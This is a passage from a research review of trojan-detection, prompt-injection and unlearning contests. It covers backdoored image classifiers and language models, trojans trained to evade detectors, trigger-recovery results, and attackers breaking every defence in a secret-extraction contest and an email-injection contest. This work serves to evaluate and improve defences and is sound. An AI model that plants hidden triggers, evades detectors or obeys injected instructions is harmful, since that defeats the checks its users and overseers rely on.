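The evaluators also asked which properties of a model made its trojan hard to find. They treated each detector as a black box and trained a decision tree to predict, from a model's known properties, whether the detector would classify it correctly. They used Shapley values, a standard way to divide the credit for a prediction among its inputs, to estimate how much each property mattered.

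In round 4, the model's architecture shifted the accuracy of the 14 detectors studied by only about half a percentage point, and the background images had only a slightly larger effect. The share of training images carrying the trigger shifted accuracy by 8.4 points, and the number of categories shifted it by 5.4. For the Perspecta-PurdueRutgers detectors, accuracy also shifted by 8.1 points depending on whether a model had one trigger or more than one. The length of training shifted accuracy by 4 to 5 points.

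Results were similar for object detection in 2022. Across 70 detectors from ten teams, architecture again had little effect on accuracy. The detectors correctly judged 94% of models trained for fewer than four passes through the data and 75% of those trained for longer. They correctly judged 67% of models with a trigger meant to cause misclassification and 89% of the others.

This makes unfamiliar architectures a less likely explanation for the failures between rounds, and changes in triggers and training a more likely one. The evidence is indirect, because every detector in the analysis was tested on its own round, where the training models could have included the same architectures. In the image round of September 2022, architecture had a small effect on average, but one team's detectors correctly classified 95% of models with the ResNet-50 architecture and only 67% of those with the MobileNet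 architecture.

The direction of the effects was inconsistent. In round 4, detectors had more trouble with trojaned models that were less accurate, while in September 2022 they had more trouble with accurate ones. Reese and colleagues contradict themselves on the share of images carrying the trigger in round 4, describing high shares as harder in their analysis and low shares as harder in their conclusion. They had only about 300 models from some 900 million possible combinations, and many properties varied uncontrolled. The analysis is more useful for choosing which properties to vary in a future test than for predicting what a detector will miss.

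The evaluators tried to extend the comparison by running older detectors on the September 2022 models, but PyTorch, the software used to build the models, had changed and the old detectors could not open the new files. Containers preserve a detector's software exactly, so the detector may not run on models made later.

### Trojans that work less often

The official rounds largely left out trojans that work only some of the time, though a real attacker might use one. According to NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge*, a catalogue of unreleased models, some models were left out of their round because they did not meet the required accuracy or attack success rate. Detectors for the rounds were therefore developed mostly on trojans that worked reliably.

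Reese and colleagues report that in a question-answering round, the detectors' median AUC fell by less than 0.05 on trojans with lower success rates. At least half the detectors therefore remained nearly as useful, although a few could have failed badly without changing the median much. In a language-model round, four detectors had a perfect AUC on the original trojans, but on the weaker ones their AUC fell to about chance in the worst case.

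The language-model result looks alarming, but it rests on 12 models. If half of them had trojans, the AUC is the share of 36 pairs in which the trojaned model gets the higher score. For a detector that guesses, the standard deviation of the AUC is

$$\sqrt{\frac{6+6+1}{12\cdot 6\cdot 6}}\approx 0.17$$

A detector that guessed at random would thus often score from 0.33 to 0.67. It would reach a perfect 1.00 only once in 924 attempts, so the original scores were probably not luck, even with so few models. The low score is much less precise. A detector with a true AUC of 0.75 would score 0.5 or less on perhaps one such set in twenty, and picking the worst of several results makes a score that low more likely. The test gives good reason to doubt that a perfect score on reliable trojans carries over to weaker ones, but measuring the drop would take many more models.

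## The 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge and what a simple classifier revealed

TrojAI's detectors mostly failed on rounds other than their own. The winning detectors in the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge did better, separating trojaned networks from clean ones almost perfectly even when the organisers changed how they inserted the trojans. Two years later, a linear classifier that looked only at the networks' weights also detected most of the contest's trojans. The trojans may have left traces in the weights, or the classifier may have learned how the organisers trained their networks.

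### Four tracks and their winners

In *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (2023), Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues describe the contest, which they organised for the NeurIPS conference. Teams in the detection track scored each network on how likely it was to be trojaned. Two other tracks used only trojaned networks. In one, teams predicted the label that the trigger produces, and in the other, they predicted the trigger's position and shape. In the fourth track, teams trained trojaned networks to evade the organisers' detectors.

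The detection track used 3,000 image classifiers, half of them trojaned, and divided them equally into training, validation and test sets. The classifiers covered four tasks: handwritten digits (MNIST), photographs in 10 or 100 categories (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100) and traffic signs (GTSRB). A trigger was either a patch of random pixels or a random pattern blended into the whole image.

The organisers wanted these trojans to be hard to find. An attacker would usually train a trojaned network from scratch, but the organisers took a clean network that was already trained and trained it further, with penalties that kept it similar to clean networks. They also trained it to ignore incorrect triggers, so that a defender could not detect the trojan by adding random patterns to images and checking whether the network kept giving the same label.

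| Track | Measure | Best baseline | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | AUC | 0.737 | 0.9998 |
| Label produced by the trigger | Accuracy | 55.7% | 98.6% |
| Position and shape of the trigger | Overlap with the true patch | 6.6% | 28.4% |
| Final round (detection) | AUC | 0.603 | 1.000 |

The winner of the detection track, a team from the trading company Exness, relied on simple summary statistics of each layer's weights, which worked well on the digits and both sets of photographs. The team also used trigger inversion. Most winning teams used different methods for different tasks, and Mazeika and colleagues leave open whether one method could do as well on all of them.

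### Trojans built to evade detection

In the attackers' track, the score was the highest AUC that any of three detectors achieved, so lower was better. Ordinary trojans scored 0.941, the organisers' own evasive trojans 0.739 and the winning entry 0.493. One of the detectors, MNTD, feeds a network specially chosen inputs and classifies the network's outputs. The organisers trained it on the winning entry's trojans, but it still detected them no better than chance.

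The scoring was flawed because it rewarded attackers for pushing two of the detectors below an AUC of 0.5. A defender can reverse such a detector's scores, which turns an AUC of 0.3 into 0.7. Mazeika and colleagues report that the winning trojans were still more evasive than the organisers' own after allowing for this.

For the final round, the organisers made 1,000 new digit classifiers using the method of NJUST, the team that came second in the attackers' track. They deliberately provided no training data. The announcement, *Final Round Dataset* (2022), explains that they wanted to test existing detectors and see how distribution shift affected them. Two entries reached an AUC of 1.000, and Exness scored 0.997. One of the perfect entries, from the team IUB, fed each classifier's weights directly into a neural network designed for time series.

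The winners therefore kept their advantage when the method of inserting trojans changed. Little else changed, since the new networks were again digit classifiers with triggers from the same distribution. NJUST had also designed its trojans to fool detectors that test a network's behaviour, so its attack was oblivious to IUB's detector, which analysed the weights. An adaptive attacker would try to make the weights look normal too, but no track required that.

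The rules also let teams use information that a buyer of a single model would not have. A team could look for patterns across all the unlabelled test networks, or guess their labels and train on the guesses. Pavel Pleskov of the Exness team asked about this on the contest forum, in *Is training on validation set allowed* (2022), and the organisers confirmed that it was allowed, though his question does not show that the team did it.

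### A linear classifier for weights

In *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024), Huster, Lin and colleagues asked whether a linear model could separate clean from trojaned networks using only their weights. They trained a separate classifier for each architecture, with inputs that come from the network's tensors, the arrays of numbers that hold each layer's weights.

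Many TrojAI networks of the same architecture started from the same pretrained model. In those cases, Huster and colleagues subtracted that model's weights, leaving only the changes made by later training. They then divided each tensor by its standard deviation so that differences in overall scale would not dominate.

Networks that start from random weights need another step because their neurons have no fixed order. Two neurons in a layer can swap places, along with their connections, without affecting what the network does. The 500th weight in one network may therefore be unrelated to the 500th weight in another. Huster and colleagues solved this by sorting each tensor's values from smallest to largest. A layer with weights 0.3, −0.1 and 0.8 and another with 0.8, 0.3 and −0.1 then produce the same list. The 500th entry is now the 500th smallest weight in every network, though sorting discards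 each weight's original position.

Most versions of the classifier use only the 25 tensors that best separate clean from trojaned networks in the training data. From these, it keeps the 1,000 entries whose individual AUCs are furthest from 0.5. If $z$ is the list of these entries, the estimated probability of a trojan is

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot z+b)}}$$

Logistic regression chooses the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ that best fit the labelled networks.

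Huster and colleagues tested the classifier on the 2022 contest's labelled training networks. They repeatedly held out a tenth of the networks and averaged the AUCs.

| Task in the 2022 contest | AUC without sorting | AUC with sorting |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| Photographs, 10 categories | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Photographs, 100 categories | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Traffic signs | 0.44 | 0.90 |

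They give no cross-entropy for these networks. Their AUCs are not directly comparable with the winner's 0.9998, because that came from the contest's test set. But one simple method clearly found most of the trojans the organisers had tried to hide.

Huster and colleagues submitted their TrojAI detectors to the official leaderboard, which scored them on hidden test models. The table shows the results for their basic version, which does not use sorting. Guessing would give a cross-entropy of 0.69.

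| TrojAI round | Models | AUC | Cross-entropy | Best other AUC | Best other cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Object detection | 0.96 | 0.26 | 0.96 | 0.17 |
| 11 | Image classification | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.96 | 0.29 |
| 13 | Object detection | 0.52 | 1.14 | 0.93 | 0.28 |
| 14 | Simulated agents | 1.00 | 0.08 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| 15 | Question answering | 0.97 | 0.25 | 0.99 | 0.34 |
| 16 | Simulated agents | 0.89 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 0.06 |

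The classifier matched or came close to the best AUC in every round except 13 and 16, although the other teams generally tailored their detectors to each round. In round 16 it ranked the models fairly well, but its probabilities were so badly calibrated that its cross-entropy was no better than guessing.

The method for building a detector carried over between contests. Huster and colleagues did not train a classifier on one contest's networks and test it on another's, and the design largely rules this out because the classifier only works on networks with matching tensors. The two photograph tasks in the 2022 contest used the same type of network, so they could have trained a classifier on the networks with 10 categories and tested it on those with 100, leaving out the final layer, but they report no such test.

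### A trace of the trojan or of the training

The best evidence that trojans leave a general trace comes from an experiment in which Huster and colleagues trained 400 small clothing-image classifiers from scratch. Some had a small checkerboard as their trigger and others a faint watermark. The researchers trained a detector on networks with one trigger and tested it on networks with the other, using different clean networks each time. Across the four combinations of trigger and architecture, the AUC was between 0.83 and 1.00 with sorting and between 0.45 and 0.63 without it.

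The detector had therefore learned something common to both triggers. But the same team had trained all the networks, and nothing suggests that it tried to hide these trojans. The experiment shows that the trace does not depend on one particular trigger, but it does not show that the trace would still appear under a different attacker's training procedure.

The other explanation is more plausible for the 2022 contest. The organisers made each trojaned network by training a clean one further, and they describe no matching extra training for the clean networks, so a detector could succeed by recognising the extra training. In July 2022, an entrant found a related loophole in the validation networks. The organisers' announcement, *Addition to the competition rules & new validation set* (2022), banned the use of obvious giveaways, such as a counter that records how many batches a layer has processed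 in training. But the rules still allowed detectors to use any feature of the trained weights, including any marks left by the extra training.

The sorting test shows that, for most networks trained from random weights, the useful information lies in the overall distribution of a layer's weights, not in particular positions. Either a trojan or extra training could alter that distribution, so the test can't tell us which one the classifier detected. For networks trained on the photographs with 100 categories, the classifier had an AUC of 1.00 even without sorting. If the neurons were in random order, many weights must have differed in the same direction regardless of position. Longer training seems at least as likely as a trojan to have caused this.

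TrojAI provides a fairer comparison in this respect because, in most rounds, both clean and trojaned models were fine-tuned from the same pretrained model. A detector therefore could not identify the trojaned models just by checking whether a model had been fine-tuned. The high scores in rounds 10, 11 and 15 support the view that trojans leave a real trace, although the fine-tuning of clean and trojaned models may have differed in other ways.

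Round 13 is evidence against a trace that can be used to detect trojans in every setting. Its training and test models came from different distributions and had different triggers, and the classifier did little better than chance. A shortage of training models does not explain this, because round 13 had about 40 for each architecture, the same as round 15, where the AUC was 0.97. Huster and colleagues conclude that their method is sensitive to major changes in how the models are made. The only entry with an AUC above 0.8 in round 13 used a form of trigger inversion.

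In round 11, Huster and colleagues also found that the weights of clean and trojaned networks overlapped so much in size that average size was useless for telling them apart. This counts against the usual explanation for why weights should reveal a trojan, which is that a trojaned network might be expected to have larger weights because it has to react strongly to a small trigger. A random forest given the size of every tensor still reached 64% accuracy, so the sizes did contain some information, but the researchers had no strong explanation for this result.

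A better test would give some clean networks the same extra training and penalties as the trojaned ones, but no trigger. If the classifier flagged these too, it would be detecting the training procedure.

### Without labelled networks

The linear classifier generally needs about 50 labelled networks of the same architecture. A company that downloads one model rarely has them. It could train its own clean and trojaned versions, which is affordable for a small image classifier but much less so for a large language model. The company's trojans would also differ from the attacker's, and round 13 suggests that this difference could ruin the detector's accuracy.

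Other methods don't need labelled networks. *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* (2021) reports that the San Diego group's outlier test on the final layer achieved 100% detection on datasets common in trojan research. The test requires no data, but it only looks for a single target category. *Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples* describes a scanner that slightly alters images from outside the model's categories and checks whether the model mistakes them for familiar ones. It can work without clean training images. Trigger inversion also needs no labelled networks, although tuning its settings on known examples helps.

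### The European Space Agency's trojan hunt

In a 2025 European Space Agency contest, entrants had to find triggers in models that forecast telemetry, the stream of measurements a spacecraft sends to Earth. They did not have a labelled set of trojaned models. In *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (2026), Kotowski, Shendy and colleagues explain that they made 45 altered copies of one clean model, 44 of them with a different trigger each. When the trigger appeared in the input, the model repeated the trigger's shape in its forecast.

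Entrants received the clean model, its training data and the 45 copies, and had to reconstruct each trigger. The organisers told them that every trigger was 75 time steps long and that the model would copy it, but not what the triggers looked like or how long the response would take. The score was the average error as a fraction of the trigger's range. A blank answer for every model scored 0.173, and the organisers' baseline scored 0.150. About half of the 217 teams beat the blank answer. The winner, AmbrosM, scored 0.044.

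AmbrosM assumed that a person had designed the triggers and that they would therefore be simple and conspicuous. The program began with 35 shapes, such as lines, steps and square waves, and adjusted the most promising one, first with small changes like shifting or stretching and then by gradient descent. The final refinement used the fact that the model copied its trigger. If $f$ is the altered model, $X$ a stretch of clean data and $\delta$ a candidate trigger, the model's response to the candidate is

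$$G(\delta)=f(X+\delta)-f(X)$$

The model's response to the true trigger $T$ is almost the same as $T$ ($G(T)\approx T$). The program repeatedly replaced the candidate with the model's response to it, which brings the candidate closer to $T$ if it starts near enough.

The method could reconstruct more than simple shapes. The organisers had included a random, rapidly changing trigger that nobody could have guessed, and AmbrosM reconstructed it accurately. A more serious limitation is that both the final refinement and the score that guided the search assume that the forecast repeats the trigger, so they would probably fail on a trojan that produced a different pattern.

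The organisers also included one copy that had received further training on clean data alone, a kind of control missing from the evidence on the 2022 contest. The top three teams all correctly gave a blank answer for it, although the second-placed team entered the blank by hand after its search repeatedly failed. One such model is too few to estimate how often these methods would raise false alarms.

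Kotowski and colleagues see strong potential for practical use, but they describe the contest as covering "just a single specific trojan horse attack scenario", citing the fixed trigger size, the relatively simple shapes and the direct copying. They also expect the leading methods to scale poorly to triggers of unknown length or models that respond after varying delays. The winning program already took 13 hours to process the 45 models. The organisers had hoped for entries that compared the weights of the clean and altered models, but all seven leading teams whose methods they could examine searched for triggers by running the models.

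## Language-model contests on trigger recovery and prompt injection

The European Space Agency's altered models repeated their triggers in their forecasts, which gave entrants something to search for. In a language model, the trigger and the text it produces can be unrelated. Teams in the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge had to recover triggers of this kind. The leading teams found inputs that produced nearly all the planted outputs, but they identified the planted triggers no better than chance. In a 2024 contest on prompt injection, attackers broke every defence at least once, including the three winning defences. Nobody appears to have tested the winning defences since.

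### A thousand planted triggers

The main question in the 2022 contest was whether an image classifier had a trojan. In 2023, entrants knew that the model had trojans and had to work out what triggered them. The organisers planted 1,000 trojans in a single language model, according to their contest page, Trojan Detection Challenge. Each trojan was a pair of texts, a trigger and the target that the model produces in response. There were 100 targets with ten triggers each. A target might be a harmful computer command, and its trigger an innocent sentence about something else.

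Teams received all 100 targets and the triggers for 20 of them, and submitted 20 guesses for each of the other 80. They also had the weights of the trojaned and original models, according to Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar (2024) in *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition*. The final phase used a newly trojaned model, lasted a week and allowed five submissions. One subtrack used a model with 1.4 billion parameters and the other a model with 6.9 billion. An entrant's account, *My submission to the TDC Trojan Detection Challenge*, reports 26 ranked entries for the smaller model and 16 for the larger.

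### Recall and attack success

Recall measures how closely a team's guesses match the planted triggers. The other score, the reverse-engineered attack success rate (REASR), measures how closely the model's output matches the target when the model receives a guess. Both use BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 based on how many words and short phrases two texts share.

Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, a paper by participants, give the formulas. For a target with $m$ planted triggers $p_1,\dots,p_m$ and a team's set of guesses $Q$, they are

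$$\text{recall}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\max_{q\in Q}\text{BLEU}(q,p_k),\qquad \text{REASR}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\text{BLEU}(o_j,t_j)$$

Here $o_j$ is the model's output for guess $j$, $t_j$ is the target the guess was meant to produce, and $n$ is the number of guesses. The organisers averaged recall over all targets and ranked teams by the mean of the two scores.

Suppose a model produces the target "All files erased" in response to either of two planted triggers, "The museum closes early on Sundays" and "My neighbour is learning the cello". One team submits two meaningless strings of words that both produce the target. By chance, they share a few words with the planted triggers, giving BLEU scores of 0.1 and 0.2. A second team recovers the museum sentence exactly, but its other guess fails to produce the target and has a BLEU score of 0.1 with the cello sentence.

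| Invented entry | Recall | REASR | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two meaningless strings that work | 0.15 | 1.00 | 0.575 |
| One planted trigger, one useless guess | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.525 |

The first team wins without having identified either trigger.

### A winner with chance-level recall

Something similar happened in the contest. The table gives results that Maloyan and colleagues report for the smaller model.

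| Method | Recall | REASR | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline with the highest recall | 0.131 | 0.030 | 0.08 |
| Public version of the winner's search method | 0.109 | 0.068 | 0.09 |
| Another published search method | 0.077 | 0.358 | 0.22 |
| Winner | 0.167 | 0.987 | 0.58 |

Maloyan and colleagues estimate that sentences drawn at random from text resembling the known triggers would have a recall of 0.14 to 0.17, because they share some phrases with the planted triggers. A team that produced every target perfectly and matched the planted triggers only by chance would therefore have a mean score of 0.57 to 0.585, and the winner's score of 0.577 falls within that range.

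Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar, who came first on the smaller model and second on the larger one, agree with this reading and write that "Nobody found the intended trojans". No team had a recall above 17% on either model. The winners' account is credible because they have little reason to play down their own result.

The win reflected skill at producing the targets. The winning team tuned a published search method that uses gradients to choose which words to change, and cut its average running time to about a seventh. But most participants had a REASR close to 100%, so this skill could hardly separate the leading teams, and small technical losses and lucky word matches may have decided some places. One team removed near-duplicates from its guesses. Recall counts only the best match for each planted trigger, so 20 varied guesses have more chances of an accidental match than 20 similar ones.

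The contest was designed to measure trigger recovery and gave it half the score, so this failure appeared under the contest's own conditions, without new data or a new attacker.

### Unintended triggers

The winning strings were mostly unintended triggers, inputs that produce a target even though nobody planted them. Trigger inversion had a similar problem with image classifiers, where small patches could change the label even in clean models. Language models have so many possible inputs that a search is far more likely to find an unintended trigger than a planted one.

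A better search does not solve this, because other inputs often produce the target more strongly than the planted triggers do. Straznickas and colleagues started their search at known planted triggers and checked whether changing a few words made the target more likely. Only 5.5% of the planted triggers in the development model, and about 33% in the final model, were the best input in their neighbourhood. From the rest, the search moved away from the correct answer. The team tried several changes to the search objective to favour planted triggers, but none worked.

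A high REASR is also weak evidence that a model has a trojan, because the same kind of search can make models without trojans produce chosen text. A company could use such a search to check whether a model can be made to output a particular dangerous command, but not to find out whether a supplier had planted that command.

The winning team also found a shortcut that depended on the contest's setup. Starting the search from a known trigger for one target often made it much faster to find an input for an unrelated target, sometimes in only one to three steps. The team suspected that training had somehow linked the trojans inside the model. A defender who knows none of the triggers could not use this shortcut.

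### Was the task too easy?

Maloyan and colleagues suggest that the organisers may have made the task easier than it could have been. They cite work showing that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can plant provably undetectable trojans in toy models. If the same were possible in large language models, contestants could find the contest's trojans only if the organisers had chosen a weaker way of planting them. This is speculative, since nobody had demonstrated such undetectable trojans beyond toy models.

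The help entrants received is a stronger reason to think the task was easier than a real investigation. Straznickas and colleagues note that a defender would usually not have the exact list of harmful outputs, examples of the triggers or the model from before the attack. Entrants had all three, but their recall was still no better than chance.

The organisers made the task harder in another respect, by using a form of adversarial training to stop standard search methods from finding triggers easily. A careless attacker might not do this. Straznickas and colleagues also think it is probably much easier to detect that a model has been tampered with than to recover the exact trigger. The 2022 results for image classifiers fit this view, since the winners were far better at detecting trojans than at reconstructing triggers. The 2023 contest did not test whether entrants could detect tampering.

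In the doctoral thesis *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, Maloyan (2026) returns to these results and hypothesises that the gap between REASR and recall grows with model size. The contest offers little support for this, because on the larger model recall was also at most 17% and the leading teams' REASR was again close to 100%. But the contest could not have tested the hypothesis well, because with REASR near its maximum and recall at chance, the gap could hardly have grown.

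A later contest on recovering triggers from code-writing models kept both scores, according to *MLRC-Bench* (2025), a benchmark that includes the task. The contest limited each guess to ten tokens (words or parts of words), down from 50 in the 2023 contest. The shorter limit allows fewer unintended triggers but does not rule them out.

### Trojaned chat models at SaTML 2024

In a contest at the 2024 SaTML conference on secure machine learning, leading entrants recovered some planted triggers, but with help that a real defender would not have. *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes how the organisers trained five chat models from the same base model and planted a different trigger in each, which disabled the model's safety training when added to a request. The top two entries compared the five models to find tokens that each represented unusually, which cut the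 search from about 32,000 tokens to a much shorter list. On a scale where 0% is the score without a trigger and 100% is the score with the planted triggers, these entries reached 91% and 84%, while the third, which did not compare the models, reached 65%. The organisers acknowledge that a defender is unlikely to have several such models, and they call for methods that work without them. They also put the trigger in 25% of the training data, although 5% is enough for a successful attack, so the triggers may have left unusually strong traces in the models. The winner also used a gradient search that needs only one model, so its lead did not come entirely from the comparison. On one model, that search found a string that worked better than the planted trigger and shared no tokens with it. The runner-up recovered one trigger exactly and missed only the last character of another. Nobody appears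 to have re-tested either entry with a single model, so it is unclear how much of their lead would remain.

### Prompt injection and attackers who adapt

Another SaTML 2024 contest had entrants design defences and then attack those of other teams, as in the 2017 image contest. *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues, 2024) describes how defenders had to protect a six-character secret in a chat model's hidden instructions. They could add their own instructions and filter the model's answers. The organisers accepted 44 of the 72 defences after checking that the model remained useful for other requests. Unlike in the 2017 contest, attackers could study each defence before the scored phase, by questioning the defended model freely. The best defence was the one that the fewest teams broke.

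Attackers obtained the secret in 4% of 137,063 conversations, but they broke all 44 defences at least once. The three winning defences all used decoys, false secrets meant to mislead attackers. Debenedetti and colleagues consider decoys a promising way to make attacks harder but warn that an adaptive attacker can get around them, especially if the decoys never change. Decoys suit this task because one random string looks much like another, but they would be less useful for stopping an assistant from deleting files. The winners' ranking reflects adaptive attacks, which makes it more informative than the 2017 defence ranking. However, there seems to be no published test of the three winners on other tasks or against new attackers.

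More recent contests mostly rank attackers, so they produce no winning defence to re-test. In *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025), the organisers chose the defences, and 839 participants sent emails to a simulated assistant to try to make it take an unauthorised action. Participants knew which type of defence they faced. Fewer than 1% of the first phase's 370,724 submissions succeeded, but this figure makes the defences look stronger than they were, since a determined attacker can keep trying. In the most complex scenario with the model GPT-4o-mini, 60% of the teams that tried eventually got past a text classifier, 32% got past a language model acting as a judge, and 17% got past all the defences combined. The organisers then strengthened the defences for a second phase, in which nobody got past the full combination on GPT-4o-mini. They changed several defences at once,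 so the result does not show which change helped.

The largest recent series has the same limitation. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public contest to attack frontier models and a benchmark of 2,679 successful attacks from it. The security company Gray Swan held the contest repeatedly from late 2025 to August 2026, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

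Most evidence from adaptive re-tests therefore concerns published defences that never won a contest. Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, had an attack success rate below 5% on older benchmarks, but 32% when Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed attacks from their contest. None of those attacks had been designed for Meta SecAlign, so an adaptive attacker might do better still. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* compares the most successful fixed attack on each of several defences with the most successful adaptive one. The adaptive attacks raised the average success rate from 21.7% to 41.8% on one small model and by 11.5 percentage points on another. They used only 40 cases per model, chosen because the model was vulnerable to them, so these gaps are approximate. Nasr and colleagues, who had bypassed twelve published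 defences, also ran a contest in which people attacked five defences across ten models.

The evidence on output filters is less clear. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defences in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that an automated adaptive attacker eventually broke every defence that relied on the model to protect itself, but obtained no secrets in 15,000 attacks on a filter that used ordinary program code to check the model's answers. Debenedetti and colleagues had concluded from their contest that attackers are likely to evade filters, even when the defender knows exactly which short string to protect. The two studies tested different filters, and one automated attacker may miss methods that dozens of competing teams would find. A contest with human attackers would be a better test of the newer filter.

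## The 2023 machine unlearning contest and its organisers' re-evaluation

Machine unlearning is the task of changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on chosen examples, using less computation than retraining it. A 2023 contest at NeurIPS ranked more than a thousand teams on this task. The organisers later tested the leading methods on a second dataset and found no settings at which the winner's method worked well. In a comparison by other researchers, the methods that had come second and fifth did much better than the winner's.

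### Forgetting some of the faces

*Machine Unlearning*, a presentation by the organisers Triantafillou, Pedregosa and colleagues, points out that European law lets people ask a company to erase their data. Deleting a photograph from a database is easy, but a model trained on the photograph may keep traces of it. The company can remove them by training a new model on the remaining data, which is expensive if the model is large or requests are frequent.

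The examples to remove are the forget set, and the rest are the retain set. The goal is for an unlearned model to match one trained only on the retain set, not to get the forgotten examples wrong. *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024), the organisers' analysis of the contest, reports that retrained models still classified 85.6% of the photographs in the forget set correctly, because a good model can judge the age of someone it has never seen. The contest's baseline, which trained the original model a little longer on the retain set alone, scored 93.6% on the same photographs, a sign that it still remembered them.

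The contest ran on Kaggle from September to November 2023 and drew 1,121 teams. The organisers had trained a ResNet-18, a small standard image classifier, to sort photographs of faces into ten age groups. The forget set was about 2% of the training images, and each person's photographs all went into the same set. Teams submitted code without seeing the photographs or the models. The code had to produce 512 unlearned models within eight hours. That allowed just under a minute per model, roughly a fifth of the time retraining would take. The organisers used a new split into forget and retain sets for the final ranking.

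### Telling unlearned models from retrained ones

Training is partly random, so retraining twice gives two slightly different models. The organisers therefore compared 512 unlearned models with 512 retrained ones. They described the calculation in *Evaluation for the NeurIPS Machine Unlearning Competition* (2023), but kept the attacks secret until the contest ended.

For each forgotten photograph, the scoring program recorded each model's confidence in the correct age group. Simple attacks then used only this number to guess whether a model was unlearned or retrained. Some attacks used a single cut-off, and others used two to pick out models whose confidence fell between them, which works when one set of models is more tightly clustered than the other.

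Let $a$ be the share of unlearned models that an attack mistakes for retrained ones, and $b$ the share of retrained models it mistakes for unlearned ones. The program computed

$$\varepsilon=\max\left\{\ln\frac{1-\delta-a}{b},\;\ln\frac{1-\delta-b}{a}\right\}$$

where $\delta$ is a small constant. An attack that guesses at random has an $\varepsilon$ of about zero, and one that separates the groups well has a high $\varepsilon$. The program kept the highest value that any attack achieved on the photograph.

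It then sorted the values into bins 0.5 wide. A photograph in the first bin earned 1 point, one in the second 0.5, one in the third 0.25, and so on. The final score was the average number of points, multiplied by two accuracy ratios:

$$\text{score}=\text{average points}\times\frac{\text{retain accuracy, unlearned}}{\text{retain accuracy, retrained}}\times\frac{\text{test accuracy, unlearned}}{\text{test accuracy, retrained}}$$

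Suppose a forget set has four photographs, the strongest attack on each makes both kinds of error equally often, and $\delta$ is zero.

| Photograph | Attack's error rate | $\varepsilon$ | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 0.41 | 1 |
| B | 30% | 0.85 | 0.5 |
| C | 20% | 1.39 | 0.25 |
| D | 10% | 2.20 | 0.0625 |

The average is 0.453. If the unlearned models classify 96% of the retain set and 92% of new photographs correctly, compared with 98% and 96% for the retrained models, the final score is 0.453 × (96/98) × (92/96), or about 0.43.

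Real scores were much lower. *Kaggleで賞金200万円ゲットした話* (toshi_k, 2024), by a member of the fifth-placed team, reports a final score of 0.0785. An entry that did equally well on every photograph would get about that score if its $\varepsilon$ were near 2, which corresponds to an attack that is wrong about 12% of the time. Even retraining would score below 1, because the attacks can pick up chance differences between two groups of 512 models. Still, this prize-winning entry was some way from making its models indistinguishable from retrained ones.

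### Damage, then repair

Most of the leading methods erased part of what the network had learned and then trained it again on the retain set. The erasure affected what the network had learned from all the photographs, but the retraining used only the retained ones. The table summarises the seven prize-winning entries.

| Rank | Team | Erasing | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fanchuan | Push answers on forgotten photographs towards equal confidence in every age group, then make them unlike answers on retained ones | Train on the retain set between rounds of erasing |
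| 2 | Kookmin | Reset 30% of the weights in the image filters | Train on the retain set, changing the other filter weights at a tenth of the usual rate |
| 3 | Seif | Add random noise to the filters | Train on the retain set, with most weight on the largest age group |
| 4 | Sebastian | Reset the 99% of weights closest to zero | Train on the retain set while matching how certain the original model was |
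| 5 | toshi_k and marvelworld | In about half the models, swap the rows and columns of each filter | Train those on the retain set, and the others on the forget set too, with some labels changed |
| 6 | Amnesiacs | Reset the first and last layers | Imitate the original model, then train on the retain set |
| 7 | Sun | Reset the last layer and add noise to randomly chosen layers | Train on the retain set |

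Kookmin reset the weights whose gradients on the forgotten and retained photographs differed least. The team chose these because, when the two gradients are similar, later training on the retain set tends to preserve what a weight learned from both sets of photographs.

### Randomness, bins and one large age group

The organisers had worried that someone would find a "backdoor" in the evaluation and win without unlearning anything. None of the winning methods appears to have done this, but several features of the evaluation favoured some methods for reasons that matter little to a person who wants a model to forget a photograph.

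One was randomness. To save computing time, the organisers ran each entry 512 times on the same original model, whereas every retrained model came from its own training run. A method with little randomness would therefore produce 512 nearly identical models, which an attack with two cut-offs can tell apart from the retrained ones. Random noise and resets make the models more varied. Triantafillou and colleagues found that the shortcut underestimated how well Fanchuan's method forgot, and they suggest this was because the method added no noise. Fanchuan's method therefore won despite the shortcut, which probably helped some of its rivals.

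The fifth-placed team, toshi_k, varied its models by making 246 with one method and 266 with another. Separately, the methods had scored 0.072 and 0.071 on the public leaderboard. The mixture scored 0.0785 in the final ranking, but that ranking used a different division of the photographs, so the gain may not all come from mixing. toshi_k also reports that mixing the finished models scored better than combining the two ideas in one method. A company that runs the procedure once would get a model from only one of the two methods.

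The same team's results suggest how much the scores depended on chance. A second mixture, with the two numbers reversed, scored 0.0756. Reversing them changed the source of only 20 of the 512 models, which should make little difference, so a gap of 0.003 between two entries is weak evidence that one is better.

The bins gave more points for progress on photographs that were already nearly forgotten. In the example above, raising the attack's error rate on photograph B from 30% to 40% would add 0.5 points. Raising it on D from 10% to 20% would add only 0.19, although the person in D is the most exposed. Ignoring D would lower the score by at most 0.0625 points. The organisers had considered scoring each entry by its worst photograph, but many methods looked alike on that measure. The teams' presentations describe no attempt to exploit the bins.

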